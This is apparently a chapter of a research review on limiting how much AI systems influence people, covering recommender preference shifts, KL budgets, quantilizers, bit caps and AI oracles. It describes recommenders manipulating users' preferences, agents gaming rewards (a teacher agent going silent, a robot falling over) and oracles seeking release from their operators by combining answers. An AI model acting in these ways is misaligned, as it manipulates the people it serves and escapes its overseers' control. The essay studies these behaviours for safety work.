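Platforms record what they show users and what users choose, but they cannot observe preferences directly. The researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. They train a neural network to estimate each user's current preferences from past lists and choices, and judge the estimates by how well they predict the next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it produce a list, simulate the user's choice, add both to the user's history and repeat.

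They measure the distance between actual and natural shifts as

D = Σ average of (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·nₜ)

where the sum runs over time steps, xₜ is the item the user chose, uₜ is the user's actual preferences and nₜ is the preferences the user would have had with the random recommender. The product xₜ·uₜ is the value of the item to somebody with preferences uₜ. The distance is large when users enjoy content that they would not have enjoyed if their preferences had developed naturally. The researchers calculate a second distance in the same way from users' initial preferences. During training, they penalise both distances, which amounts to rewarding the recommender for content that suits the user's actual, initial and natural preferences, with equal weight on each.

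#### What happened in simulation

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because no real experiment would reveal people's true preferences. They represent preferences and content as directions on a circle, and users' preferences start near 130 degrees. Over time, users adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Their choices are more predictable when their preferences are around 80 degrees, and especially around 270, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. With random content, preferences mostly drift towards 80 degrees.

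The comparison covers a myopic recommender, which maximises engagement with the next item, and a long-horizon one, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. The long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences strongly away from where they started and into one region, on the opposite side from where they would have drifted naturally. The myopic one did the same to a lesser degree.

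The table gives totals averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. The last two columns give the content's value under the actual preferences minus its value under the initial or natural preferences.

| Recommender | Value under actual preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
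| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but with content that users would on balance have disliked if their preferences had developed naturally. The penalty reduced the distance between the recommender's induced preference shifts and natural shifts from 8.58 to 0.71. It also cut engagement by 30%, to below that of the unpenalized myopic recommender. The researchers describe this loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

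The researchers add up the three values to score each recommender. The long-horizon recommender scores 6.33 without the penalty and 16.05 with it, while the myopic one scores 9.69 without the penalty. The score of 16.05 is weak evidence that users would be better off, because the researchers trained that recommender to maximise the same sum. It does show that the penalty changes behaviour in the intended direction.

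The distance of −0.93 means that users would have valued the content more under their initial preferences than they did under their actual ones. A KL divergence is never negative, so a regulator could not simply replace one measure with the other. The choice of baseline also matters, since the same recommender scores −0.93 against one baseline and 0.71 against the other.

These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real platform would not have. When the researchers used their learned model instead, the estimated distance from natural shifts was 3.53 for the long-horizon recommender without a penalty, less than half the true 8.58, and 1.54 for the penalised one, whose true distance was 0.71. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, so they are accurate enough for choosing between them but not for enforcing a limit. If the limit were 5, the recommender without a penalty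 would appear to comply while exceeding it by a wide margin.

The learned model worked better for training than for measurement. A recommender trained entirely on simulated choices from the model scored 15.52 when evaluated with the true preferences, close to the 16.05 achieved with full access to the simulated users.

#### Safe shifts

The researchers treat initial preferences and natural shifts as "safe shifts", meaning changes they trust not to be especially harmful. They admit that any list of safe shifts will probably be incomplete, so the method will also penalise some harmless recommenders. For example, a reader who takes up gardening after the news service recommends a good column has departed from the natural shift, though few people would object.

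They also chose a simulation in which a long-horizon recommender would have an incentive to shift users' preferences and would act on it, which may not be true of every real platform. Half of their training data came from a recommender that chose its content at random 80% of the time. A platform that has rarely shown random feeds would have much less evidence of how those feeds affect people.

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues return to natural shifts and find further problems. A system that judges its actions by a person's natural preferences won't help the person develop beyond them, and it can still push people into changes they will regret. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life once he had it. If the AI system goes by his natural preferences, it should urge him to become a poet.

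A stricter rule would forbid any departure from natural development, but in most of the paper's examples a system can comply only by doing nothing. Another rule uses inaction as a minimum standard. The system may influence a person only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. This would allow some teaching and therapy, but where a person's possible preferences conflict, inaction may again be the only option.

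### Human advisers and agreed content

A human-adviser baseline counts only the influence an AI system has beyond what a competent person would have in the same role. This suits services meant to change people. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the standard in education, so a tutoring program would not use up its budget by teaching as much as a tutor does. For the news service, the equivalent is a front page put together by journalists.

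The hospital could estimate this baseline by randomly assigning patients to the assistant or to a human professional. The result would depend on which professional it chose, since a surgical nurse and a physiotherapist may give different advice. Comparing the assistant with a human also leaves out any influence that the human would have had too. If a company compared its AI sales agent with a pushy salesperson, an equally pushy agent would have a measured influence of zero.

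Kanwal and Tran's paper also contains the closest recent proposal to an influence budget. At each step, they measure the distance between the average preferences a person would have under the AI system and those the person would have under a chosen baseline. One limit, B, applies to the sum of these distances over time, and another applies to the distance at any single step. They report no experiment and leave open the choice of baseline, distance measure and limits.

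Because B applies to a sum over time, one lasting change of 0.1 uses up 3 units over 30 steps, even if the system does nothing after the first step. The second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the gap from the baseline, so the system could open the whole gap in one step. Comparing averages can also hide influence. If a system were equally likely to make a moderate voter strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing, the average would still be moderate.

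The last baseline is content the person has agreed to see, which could also serve as a standard for audits. A subscriber might ask for local transport news first, and a patient might ask for the published success rates of both treatments. Against this baseline, only the effect of departing from the request counts as influence. The news service scores zero in the bridge example because subscribers would have learned just as much from the feed they asked for. To estimate this baseline, a company would produce both the agreed feed and the actual feed, then randomly assign each user to one of them.

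Agreement does not make the content accurate, so a subscriber who asked for a misleading commentator could end up badly misinformed without any measured influence. People also change their minds. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. The company must decide which of her instructions to use as the baseline. It could instead use what she would choose after careful deliberation, but nobody can observe that directly.

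### The moving baseline

Most of these comparisons become harder to make once people use AI systems every day. In the hospital example, 58% of patients would have chosen surgery after using an ordinary search engine. If the search engine puts AI-written summaries above its results, that figure already includes the influence of another AI system. The patient's doctor may use an AI system too. A trial that withholds the hospital's assistant would then measure only what one more AI system adds.

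People may also refuse to go without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this while measuring how much AI tools speed up software developers. Its experiment assigns some tasks to be done with AI and others without. METR reports a significant increase in developers who declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and it believes this has probably lowered its estimate of the speed-up. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part. The experiment was about productivity, but a trial of influence could also miss the people who depend most on an assistant if they refuse to give it up, and they may be the people the assistant influences most.

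*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* notes that earlier recommenders may already have pushed users to extremes, so a forecast that starts from users' current preferences misses the harm already done. The researchers propose using one model to estimate a user's original preferences from later behaviour, and another to simulate how those preferences would have developed with a different recommender from the start. They tested this method in a simulation, where they could check its estimates, which nobody could do on a real platform. The estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than the forward forecasts.

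Temporarily restoring the baseline can also change the system being tested. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, explains that if a platform has been showing users too little of some kind of content, a temporary change to the feed can produce new data about how much they like it. The recommender may then behave differently after the experiment, but only if the platform uses those data in its next update. To avoid this, a company that shows random feeds to estimate natural shifts would have to keep the resulting data out of training.

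The simplest alternative is to compare each new version of a system with the last one, but this can hide a large total change. Suppose the hospital updates its assistant six times, and each update raises the share of patients choosing surgery by five percentage points, from 50% to 80% overall. The largest influence of any single update is 0.007 nats, while the divergence between the last version and the original 50% is 0.193 nats. The hospital can calculate the second figure only if it recorded patients' choices before it introduced the assistant. Even then, an old record becomes less useful as treatments improve and patients learn about them from other sources.

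## Keeping the AI system's outputs close to a trusted model

Because people's responses are hard to measure, several proposals instead limit the model's outputs by keeping them close to those of a reference model. The reference model is a weaker or better-understood model that the developer trusts.

### From the reply to the patient's choice

By the data-processing inequality, limiting how far an AI system's replies diverge from a reference model's also limits how far its effect on people's choices can diverge. Let Y be the reply a patient receives and Z the treatment the patient then chooses. Let P be the joint distribution of Y and Z when the hospital's assistant writes the reply, and Q their joint distribution when the reference model writes it. The proof assumes that patients react to a given reply in the same way whichever model wrote it.

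The chain rule can split the divergence of the pair (Y, Z) in either order. Taking the reply first gives

D(P(Y,Z)‖Q(Y,Z)) = D(P(Y)‖Q(Y)) + 0.

The second term is zero because, for any given reply, the choice has the same distribution under P and Q. Taking the choice first gives

D(P(Y,Z)‖Q(Y,Z)) = D(P(Z)‖Q(Z)) + average of D(P(Y|z)‖Q(Y|z)).

This average cannot be negative, so the two equations together give

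D(P(Z)‖Q(Z)) ≤ D(P(Y)‖Q(Y)).

If the distribution of the assistant's replies stays within ε nats of the reference model's, then the distribution of patients' choices, and of everything that follows from them, also stays within ε nats of what it would be under the reference model. The same argument works for long conversations. Given the same conversation so far, patients respond in the same way whichever model they are talking to, so their messages add nothing to the divergence and the hospital only has to add up the terms for the assistant's words.

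Suppose the reference model recommends surgery in half of its replies and the assistant does so in 80%. The divergence between their replies is 0.193 nats. If 60% of patients choose surgery after a reply that recommends it and 40% after one that does not, the assistant raises the share choosing surgery from 50% to 56%. The divergence between the patients' choices is only 0.007 nats, because patients do not always follow the recommendation.

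The limit on text can therefore be much stricter than necessary. It also counts differences in wording. If the reference model writes "80%" half the time and "four in five" the other half, an assistant that always writes "four in five" uses 0.693 nats of the limit, though hardly any patient would decide differently. The guarantee fails if patients trust the assistant more because they know it is the newer model, or if the assistant can also book operations and the hospital measures only its text.

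### Blending a strong model with a harmless one

Bostock's 2024 post *To limit impact, limit KL divergence* relies on this inequality in its proposal to blend the outputs of a powerful model with those of a harmless one. The system does this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a weighted average, the blend is

M = (1 − a)H + aS

where H is the harmless model's distribution, S is the strong model's, and a is the largest weight between 0 and 1 that keeps D(M‖H) within the budget for that step. Suppose the harmless model gives the word "surgery" a probability of 50%, the strong model gives it 90%, and "physiotherapy" is the only alternative. A budget of 0.02 nats allows a weight of 0.25, which makes the probability of "surgery" 60%. Where the two models agree, the weight can be 1 and the strong model writes freely.

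By the chain rule, the budgets for all the steps add up to a budget for the whole conversation. Bostock considers letting the system use more of the budget on some tokens than on others, but warns that the system could see whether chance had already produced an unlikely word and plan accordingly. If the budget ran out, the harmless model would continue the conversation alone.

Bostock acknowledges that this guarantees little. The highest possible probability of a catastrophe grows roughly in proportion to the budget, while the benefit may grow only with the budget's square root. If the usefulness of replies follows a bell curve under the harmless model, a budget of ε can raise the average by at most √(2ε) standard deviations. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.4 nats doubles this gain, from 0.45 to 0.89 standard deviations. For a catastrophe that the harmless model would cause once in a million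 cases, the same increase multiplies the highest permitted probability by about three and a half, from 1.2% to 4.1%. Bostock concludes that security measures effective against the weaker model might not work against the blend.

Bostock tested the idea on an artificial sequence task, without a real language model or people. One model learned to predict the next item, and another learned by reinforcement learning to earn a score between 0 and 5. Bostock then calculated the best score obtainable at each distance from the predictor. Even at large distances, this score stayed well below what the reinforcement-learning model could reach, because the predictor gave high probability to answers that were useless for the task. With an untrained network as the reference, the best score approached the maximum. At small distances, the trained predictor allowed higher scores than the untrained network,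 which Bostock could not explain.

#### Allowing only likely actions

A commenter on the post objects that a KL limit protects poorly against rare events. The commenter would instead let the strong model choose only from the most likely actions that together make up 98% of the safe model's probability, and argues that if the safe model never had more than a 1% chance of taking a deadly action, the strong model could not take one.

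This rule works when a few safe actions have most of the probability. If the safe model spreads its probability evenly over 100 actions, 98 of them stay available, and if one of those is deadly, the strong model could choose it every time. A harmful reply can also consist entirely of likely words. The rule hardly restricts ordinary advice either. Surgery and physiotherapy would both be allowed, so the strong model could recommend surgery to everyone.

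### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how many times more likely an action can become than it is under a trusted distribution, such as one describing what a human would do. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as an agent that ranks that distribution's actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top few per cent.

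Suppose the hospital has 1,000 letters to patients written by its nurses, and software scores each letter by how satisfied patients are likely to be with it. A 0.1-quantilizer sends one of the 100 highest-scoring letters at random. If one of the 1,000 letters contains a dangerous error, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100 chance of sending it. A system that always sent the top-scoring letter might send that one every time, especially if the error made it more reassuring.

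Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the general rule that a q-quantilizer takes any action a with probability at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the action's probability under the trusted distribution. If costs are never negative, multiplying this bound by each action's cost and summing over all actions shows that the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This is Taylor's guarantee, and it holds even if the costs are unknown. Among strategies that meet this guarantee, quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility.

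In influence-budget terms, a q-quantilizer keeps the maximum divergence within ln(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. At that setting, it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 100,000, whereas a KL budget of the same size would permit 20%. The same cap applies to patients' decisions, since averaging over letters cannot increase the largest probability ratio. But the cap is very loose for ordinary choices. Any outcome that already happens in at least 10% of cases could become certain, so the cap would not protect a patient who was undecided between surgery and physiotherapy.

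The cap also weakens with repetition. With q = 0.1, it rises to a factor of 100 over two independent rounds and 10 billion over ten. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when what the score leaves out can do great harm but only limited good. When it can do only limited harm, either copying the demonstrations or maximising the score has a better guarantee. In three simulated tasks, agents that maximised the score exploited its flaws. One agent, rewarded for making a hopping robot lean forward, made it fall over. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, but one clearly beat simple imitation only in the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee.

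*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limit as too restrictive, because it constrains an agent's planning even where there is no danger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilizers as appealing but raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from.

### The KL penalty in language-model training

As *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) sets out, training a language model on human ratings with a KL penalty means searching for the model π that maximises

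average reward − β D(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this stage of training and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes training more stable and discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Rearranging the formula shows that the best π multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

This penalty discourages divergence, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give two replies, and β is 1. If the first reply earns one point more than the second, training raises its probability to 73%, a divergence of 0.11 nats. If it earns five points more, the probability rises to 99.3% and the divergence to 0.65 nats. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, but this doesn't guarantee a limit for any particular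 conversation, because the penalty is averaged over the situations the model meets. A model that diverged by 0.7 nats with one user in 100 and not at all with the rest would average 0.007 nats.

The penalty also uses the wrong baseline for limiting influence. It compares the model with its earlier version, and neither the formula nor the training measures what users would have believed without the model.

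*Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the penalty does not prevent exploitation of errors in the reward when these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size increases. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million reply to 1.2% adds 0.1 nats of divergence from the trusted model. With β at 1, this increases the training objective if the rating system overrates the reply by more than about 8 points. For a reply a million times rarer, an error of about 21 points is enough. Training therefore favours the worst replies whenever the errors grow faster than the logarithm of their rarity.

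*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares other penalties in five environments. Penalising changes in the situations a system brings about worked better than penalising changes in its actions alone. In a simulation of glucose control, for example, this meant penalising differences between the patient's glucose levels and those under the original policy. Chi-squared divergence, which averages probability ratios instead of their logarithms, also often worked better than KL divergence.

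*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less encouraging results from four simple grid-based games. In many cases, no penalty weight favoured an agent trained on the true reward over both the safe starting agent and one that exploited a flawed reward. A hospital could face the same problem if any penalty strong enough to prevent harmful persuasion also prevented better advice.

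### Staying close to an imitation

The reference model is usually only an approximation of the people a developer trusts. For example, a developer may trust a group of nurses, train a model to predict what they would write, and then keep the assistant's outputs close to that model's. Cohen and colleagues show why the assistant's outputs may still be very different from what the nurses would write.

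Two small KL divergences can combine into one larger than their sum, which cannot happen with distances. If the reference model raises the share of patients choosing surgery from 50% to 60%, the divergence is 0.020 nats. An assistant that stays within 0.020 nats of the reference model can raise the share further, to 69.6%. That is 0.079 nats from the original 50%, nearly four times the divergence of either step.

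In the worst case the total is infinite. Suppose the nurses would never tell a patient to ignore a loss of bladder control, but the imitation gives this advice with probability one in 1,000. The imitation still fits the nurses' behaviour almost perfectly, since the divergence of the nurses from the imitation is about 0.001 nats. An assistant identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the nurses, because it sometimes gives advice they never would.

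#### Why unusual situations are dangerous

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simple ones. In a situation it has never seen, this predictor must allow that people may behave differently from before. One simple possibility is that they will start doing whatever earns the highest reward.

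If the predictor gives this possibility a weight w, then it assigns any sequence of reward-maximising actions at least w times the probability that a reward maximiser would. The maximiser's total KL divergence from the predictor is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long it continues. For a weight of one in 1,000, this limit is 6.9 nats. Once the agent has diverged by that much, it can keep following the strategy with almost no further divergence.

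More training data hardly helps, because any new, easily described event provides another opportunity. The simplest event that has not yet happened grows more complicated over time, but extremely slowly. The theorem applies to an idealised predictor that nobody could build, so whether it matters for real language models is an empirical question.

#### The silent teacher

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward, between 0 and 1, depended on how positive another program judged the student's replies to be. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

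The researchers first tried the usual penalty per token, but it either became too small to matter once the agent found a good strategy or prevented the agent from learning at all. They therefore built the agent so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained four agents with the smaller budget and three with the larger, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

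With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, silence was the expected pattern, so continuing it used little more of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably.

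GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations and chose the better one.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against original model | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against original model | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 82.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the original model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model of it, though they did not measure this directly. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the average divergence per token was smaller. They therefore recommend limiting the total divergence.

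The experiment shows that a strict limit on divergence can leave room for an obvious change in behaviour. It does not confirm the whole theorem, which supposes that the strategy is simple because it maximises the reward, whereas silence was simple for other reasons.

#### A more cautious imitation

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a pessimistic one, built from a set of plausible models of the trusted person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. Suppose a nurse always recommends either surgery or physiotherapy, and three models put the probability of surgery at 40%, 45% and 50%. The pessimistic model gives surgery 40% and physiotherapy 50%. The remaining 10% is the probability that the system asks a human for help.

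If one of the plausible models is correct, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than its true probability. A system that stays within a KL budget of the pessimistic model therefore also stays within that budget of the nurse, and it cannot do anything the nurse would never do.

One drawback is that the system sometimes refuses to act. In theory it asks for help less often as it learns, but nobody has a practical way to train such a model, so the researchers could not test it. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may prevent a system from finding better solutions than people would.

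### Tests on language models

The closest practical version of Bostock's proposal comes from copyright protection. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) defines a model as safe if, for any prompt and any protected work, its outputs stay within a set divergence of those of a model trained without that work. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) enforces this kind of limit during text generation. It combines a small model trained on freely licensed text with a large one that may have memorised books.

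For each token, the system chooses the distribution closest to the large model's that stays within a KL budget of the small model's. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two, computed by raising each model's probabilities to a power, multiplying them and rescaling the result. Unused budget carries forward to later tokens. If the prompt looks like something the large model has memorised, the system starts with a smaller budget.

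In one pairing, the small model had 1.8 billion parameters and the large one had 70 billion. At settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models, the combined system got 53% of its factual claims right, compared with 9% for the small model alone. It scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, compared with the small model's 3.0, and ran about 1.1 times slower than the large model.

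This suggests that a limit on outputs can be useful with little downside, but the budgets tested were far too large to limit influence. He and colleagues tried between 0.1 and 20 nats per token for up to 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 nats in total. Making a 50% option certain takes 0.693 nats. The method works against copying because a model reciting a memorised passage must diverge sharply from the trusted model at one token after another. But recommending surgery can take a single word, and carrying unused budget forward would let an assistant save it for that word.

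The guarantee is incomplete even for copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the 2023 definition and still enable people to copy protected works word for word.

### Which model to trust

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method for developers who have several models, some of them safe, but don't know which ones are. The method draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model assigns to that output. If s models are assumed to be safe, it accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. After a set number of rejections, it returns no answer.

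The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources secretly encoded a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would produce such an image a third of the time. With R = 4, the method always produced an image and never chose one with a hidden number, but 30 prompts are too few to rule out occasional failures.

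The method protects against outputs that safe models would almost never produce. It is less useful against a bias in ordinary advice. Suppose two safe models recommend surgery 50% and 55% of the time, and a third model recommends it 99% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 4, the combined system recommends surgery about 69% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even safe language models may seldom assign similar probabilities to the same long text, in which case the system would often refuse to answer. If all the models are unsafe, the output will be too.

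Commercial models already favour some recommendations over others. *Behavioural feasible set* reports tests with 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is rising but still legal. A version of the Llama model favoured the more cautious or ethical option in half of the dilemmas before its developer trained it to follow instructions and safety rules, and in 95% afterwards. When it had favoured that option, prompts pushing the other way, about shareholders, competition or a financial crisis, reversed its recommendation 67% of the time before the training and 8.8% afterwards. The reversal rate was 25% for GPT-5 mini and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

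This stability might reassure a hospital that wants a predictable assistant, but it also preserves whatever priorities the developer built in. When asked to rank groups affected by a business decision, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of answers before the training and 28% afterwards, while the share putting customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The tests measured how hard it was to change the models' answers with these prompts, not how large a KL deviation the companies' training permits.

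A limit on how far outputs can deviate from a reference model also preserves any manipulation by that model. Suppose half of patients would choose surgery without any AI system, but a reference model trained on a private clinic's advertising exaggerates the dangers of waiting and raises the share to 80%. An assistant whose replies stay within 0.02 nats of that model's can lower the share only to 71.6%, even if it gives accurate information. Its influence compared with no AI system would still be at least 0.097 nats, almost five times the limit. The hospital would have to measure how the reference model affects patients to discover this, which requires the kind of trial that the limit on outputs was supposed to avoid.

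## Limiting how much information reaches a person

A limit on distance from a reference model is only as good as that model. A cap on the number of bits an AI system may send needs no trusted model, because its baseline is a message picked at random. Under a cap of n bits, the system chooses among 2^n messages, so one bit allows a yes or no, and 10 bits allow 1,024 different replies.

### The bound on rare outcomes

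Suppose the hospital's assistant must send one of 2^n messages, and let p(m) be the probability that a patient refuses life-saving treatment after reading message m. If the hospital picked the message at random, the probability of a refusal would be the average

p̄ = [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(2^n)] / 2^n.

Probabilities are never negative, so no single p(m) can exceed the sum in the brackets, which equals 2^n times p̄. Therefore

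p(m) ≤ 2^n p̄

for every message, including the worst one. The inequality holds however capable the system is and whatever its goal. With 10 bits, an outcome that random messages would cause once in a million cases stays at or below 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand.

| Bits | Possible messages | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million outcome | Highest probability of a 1% outcome |
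|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a million | 2% |
| 5 | 32 | 32 in a million | 32% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 | no limit |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | no limit | no limit |

In the terms of earlier sections, a cap of n bits is a maximum-divergence budget of n ln 2 nats. Even one bit can raise an outcome's probability from 50% under random messages to 100%, so the cap helps only with outcomes that are rare under random messages.

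The guarantee therefore depends on manipulative messages being rare among random ones. This seems plausible if a random message is a string of random letters, since most such strings are nonsense. But 10 bits can encode only two letters. A 20-letter reply takes 94 bits, and the bound allows the probability of a refusal to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10^28.

The hospital could instead let its staff write a list of 1,024 full replies. If one of them would persuade every patient to refuse treatment, a random pick would cause a refusal about once in a thousand cases, but the assistant could cause one every time by choosing that reply. If random picks cause a refusal only once in a million cases, no reply on the list can cause a refusal in more than about 0.1% of patients. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for random picks is that low, the staff would need to send about three million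 randomly chosen replies without a refusal.

Some harmful messages are common among the sensible answers an assistant could give. If the assistant may name either of two clinics, and one has poor infection control, answering at random sends half the patients to that clinic, and one bit of information is enough for the assistant to send all of them there.

The hospital would have to count every choice open to the assistant. Ten yes-or-no answers add up to 10 bits. If the assistant can also choose which second of a minute to reply in, the timing can carry almost six more bits, so the hospital would have to release replies at fixed times.

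### Question-answering systems with restricted answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a cap of this kind for an "oracle", an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The paper assumes that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that it earns the highest reward by getting its operators to release it, and that at least one possible answer would get them to do so.

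A low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a fixed list of answers that its designers believe are safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Every allowed answer must be safe, because a single dangerous one would be enough for the oracle to escape.

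Safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each oracle would choose among 32 safe messages, but some of the 1,024 combinations might be dangerous, and both oracles would gain from producing one. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow splitting the question only if the operators can check and reward the first half of the answer before they ask for the second. For the same reason, each oracle's reward must depend on a single answer and not on what happens after later questions.

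A short answer can also cause the outcome it predicts. If an oracle names the share it expects to rise most next week, investors may buy that share and so raise its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it. If the operators must act on an answer to test it, they can add a comparison. For example, a funder could support the research project that the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle for the difference in results.

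These precautions address escape rather than everyday influence, since a safe answer can still settle a patient's decision.

#### Answers that nobody reads

The paper's other design, the counterfactual oracle, has no cap on the length of its answers. In a small, randomly chosen share of cases, the operators never see the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, people can read the answer, but only after the oracle's task has ended without a reward. The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers, and it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

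Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design on 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the oracle's prediction, the companies earned profits between 0 and 25. When a prediction was published, investors and customers responded to it, and the company instead earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6.

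The oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict almost perfectly in cases where its prediction was hidden, but its published predictions stayed wrong. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have had an incentive to predict 10.5, because publishing that number would make it come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle has no such incentive, but publishing its answer still raised the company's profit by 30%.

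The design also works only for questions that the automated system can score. If a hospital asked whether a treatment would work, it would have to give the treatment in the hidden cases too, so that the answers could be scored. If the staff responded to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first might base its prediction on how people react to the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the world model that the oracle uses to choose them, so the operators can read every answer.

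### Mutual information

A cap on message length counts what a system could send. Mutual information measures how much a person's choice actually depends on the message. For a message M and a choice C,

I(M; C) = Σ P(m) D(P(C|m) ‖ P(C)),

where the sum runs over the possible messages. For each message, one takes the KL divergence between the choices of people who receive it and the choices of everybody pooled together, and then averages these divergences according to how often the system sends each message.

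Suppose the assistant recommends surgery to a random half of patients and physiotherapy to the rest, and that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second choose surgery. The pooled share is 50%, and each group's divergence from it is 0.020 nats, or 0.029 bits. The average divergence, also 0.029 bits, is the mutual information between the recommendation and the choice, although the recommendation takes one bit to send. The random assignment matters because if the assistant recommended surgery to patients who already wanted it, the mutual information would be positive even if nobody paid attention to the advice.

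A message of n bits shares at most n bits of mutual information with anything. But a choice between two treatments contains at most one bit, so a cap of one bit or more does not restrict that choice.

Mutual information has an unsuitable baseline for limiting influence because it compares the effect of each message only with the effects of the system's other messages. Suppose an assistant told every patient to have surgery, and this raised the share who did so from 50% to 90%. The mutual information between its advice and the patients' choices would be zero because the advice never varied. The KL divergence of their choices from those they would have made without the assistant would be 0.368 nats.

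Researchers can calculate the mutual information between artificial agents and use it in training. Jaques and colleagues define an influence reward as the KL divergence for one particular action, and prove that its average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) also rewards agents for mutual information, but between whole sequences of behaviour.

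In one experiment, Jaques and colleagues let each agent send a symbol to the others at every step, and rewarded the sender for changing what the others did. In a game where agents must clean a river before apples will grow, the best version used nine symbols, or about 3.2 bits per step. The group scored 166, compared with 89 for standard agents that had neither the symbols nor the reward. In a second game, with seven symbols, the scores were 951 and 485.

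Most symbols had little effect. A sender's influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Agents that were more influenced by others also tended to collect more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other game. This fits the researchers' argument that these agents respond only to useful messages.

### The prosecutor and the judge

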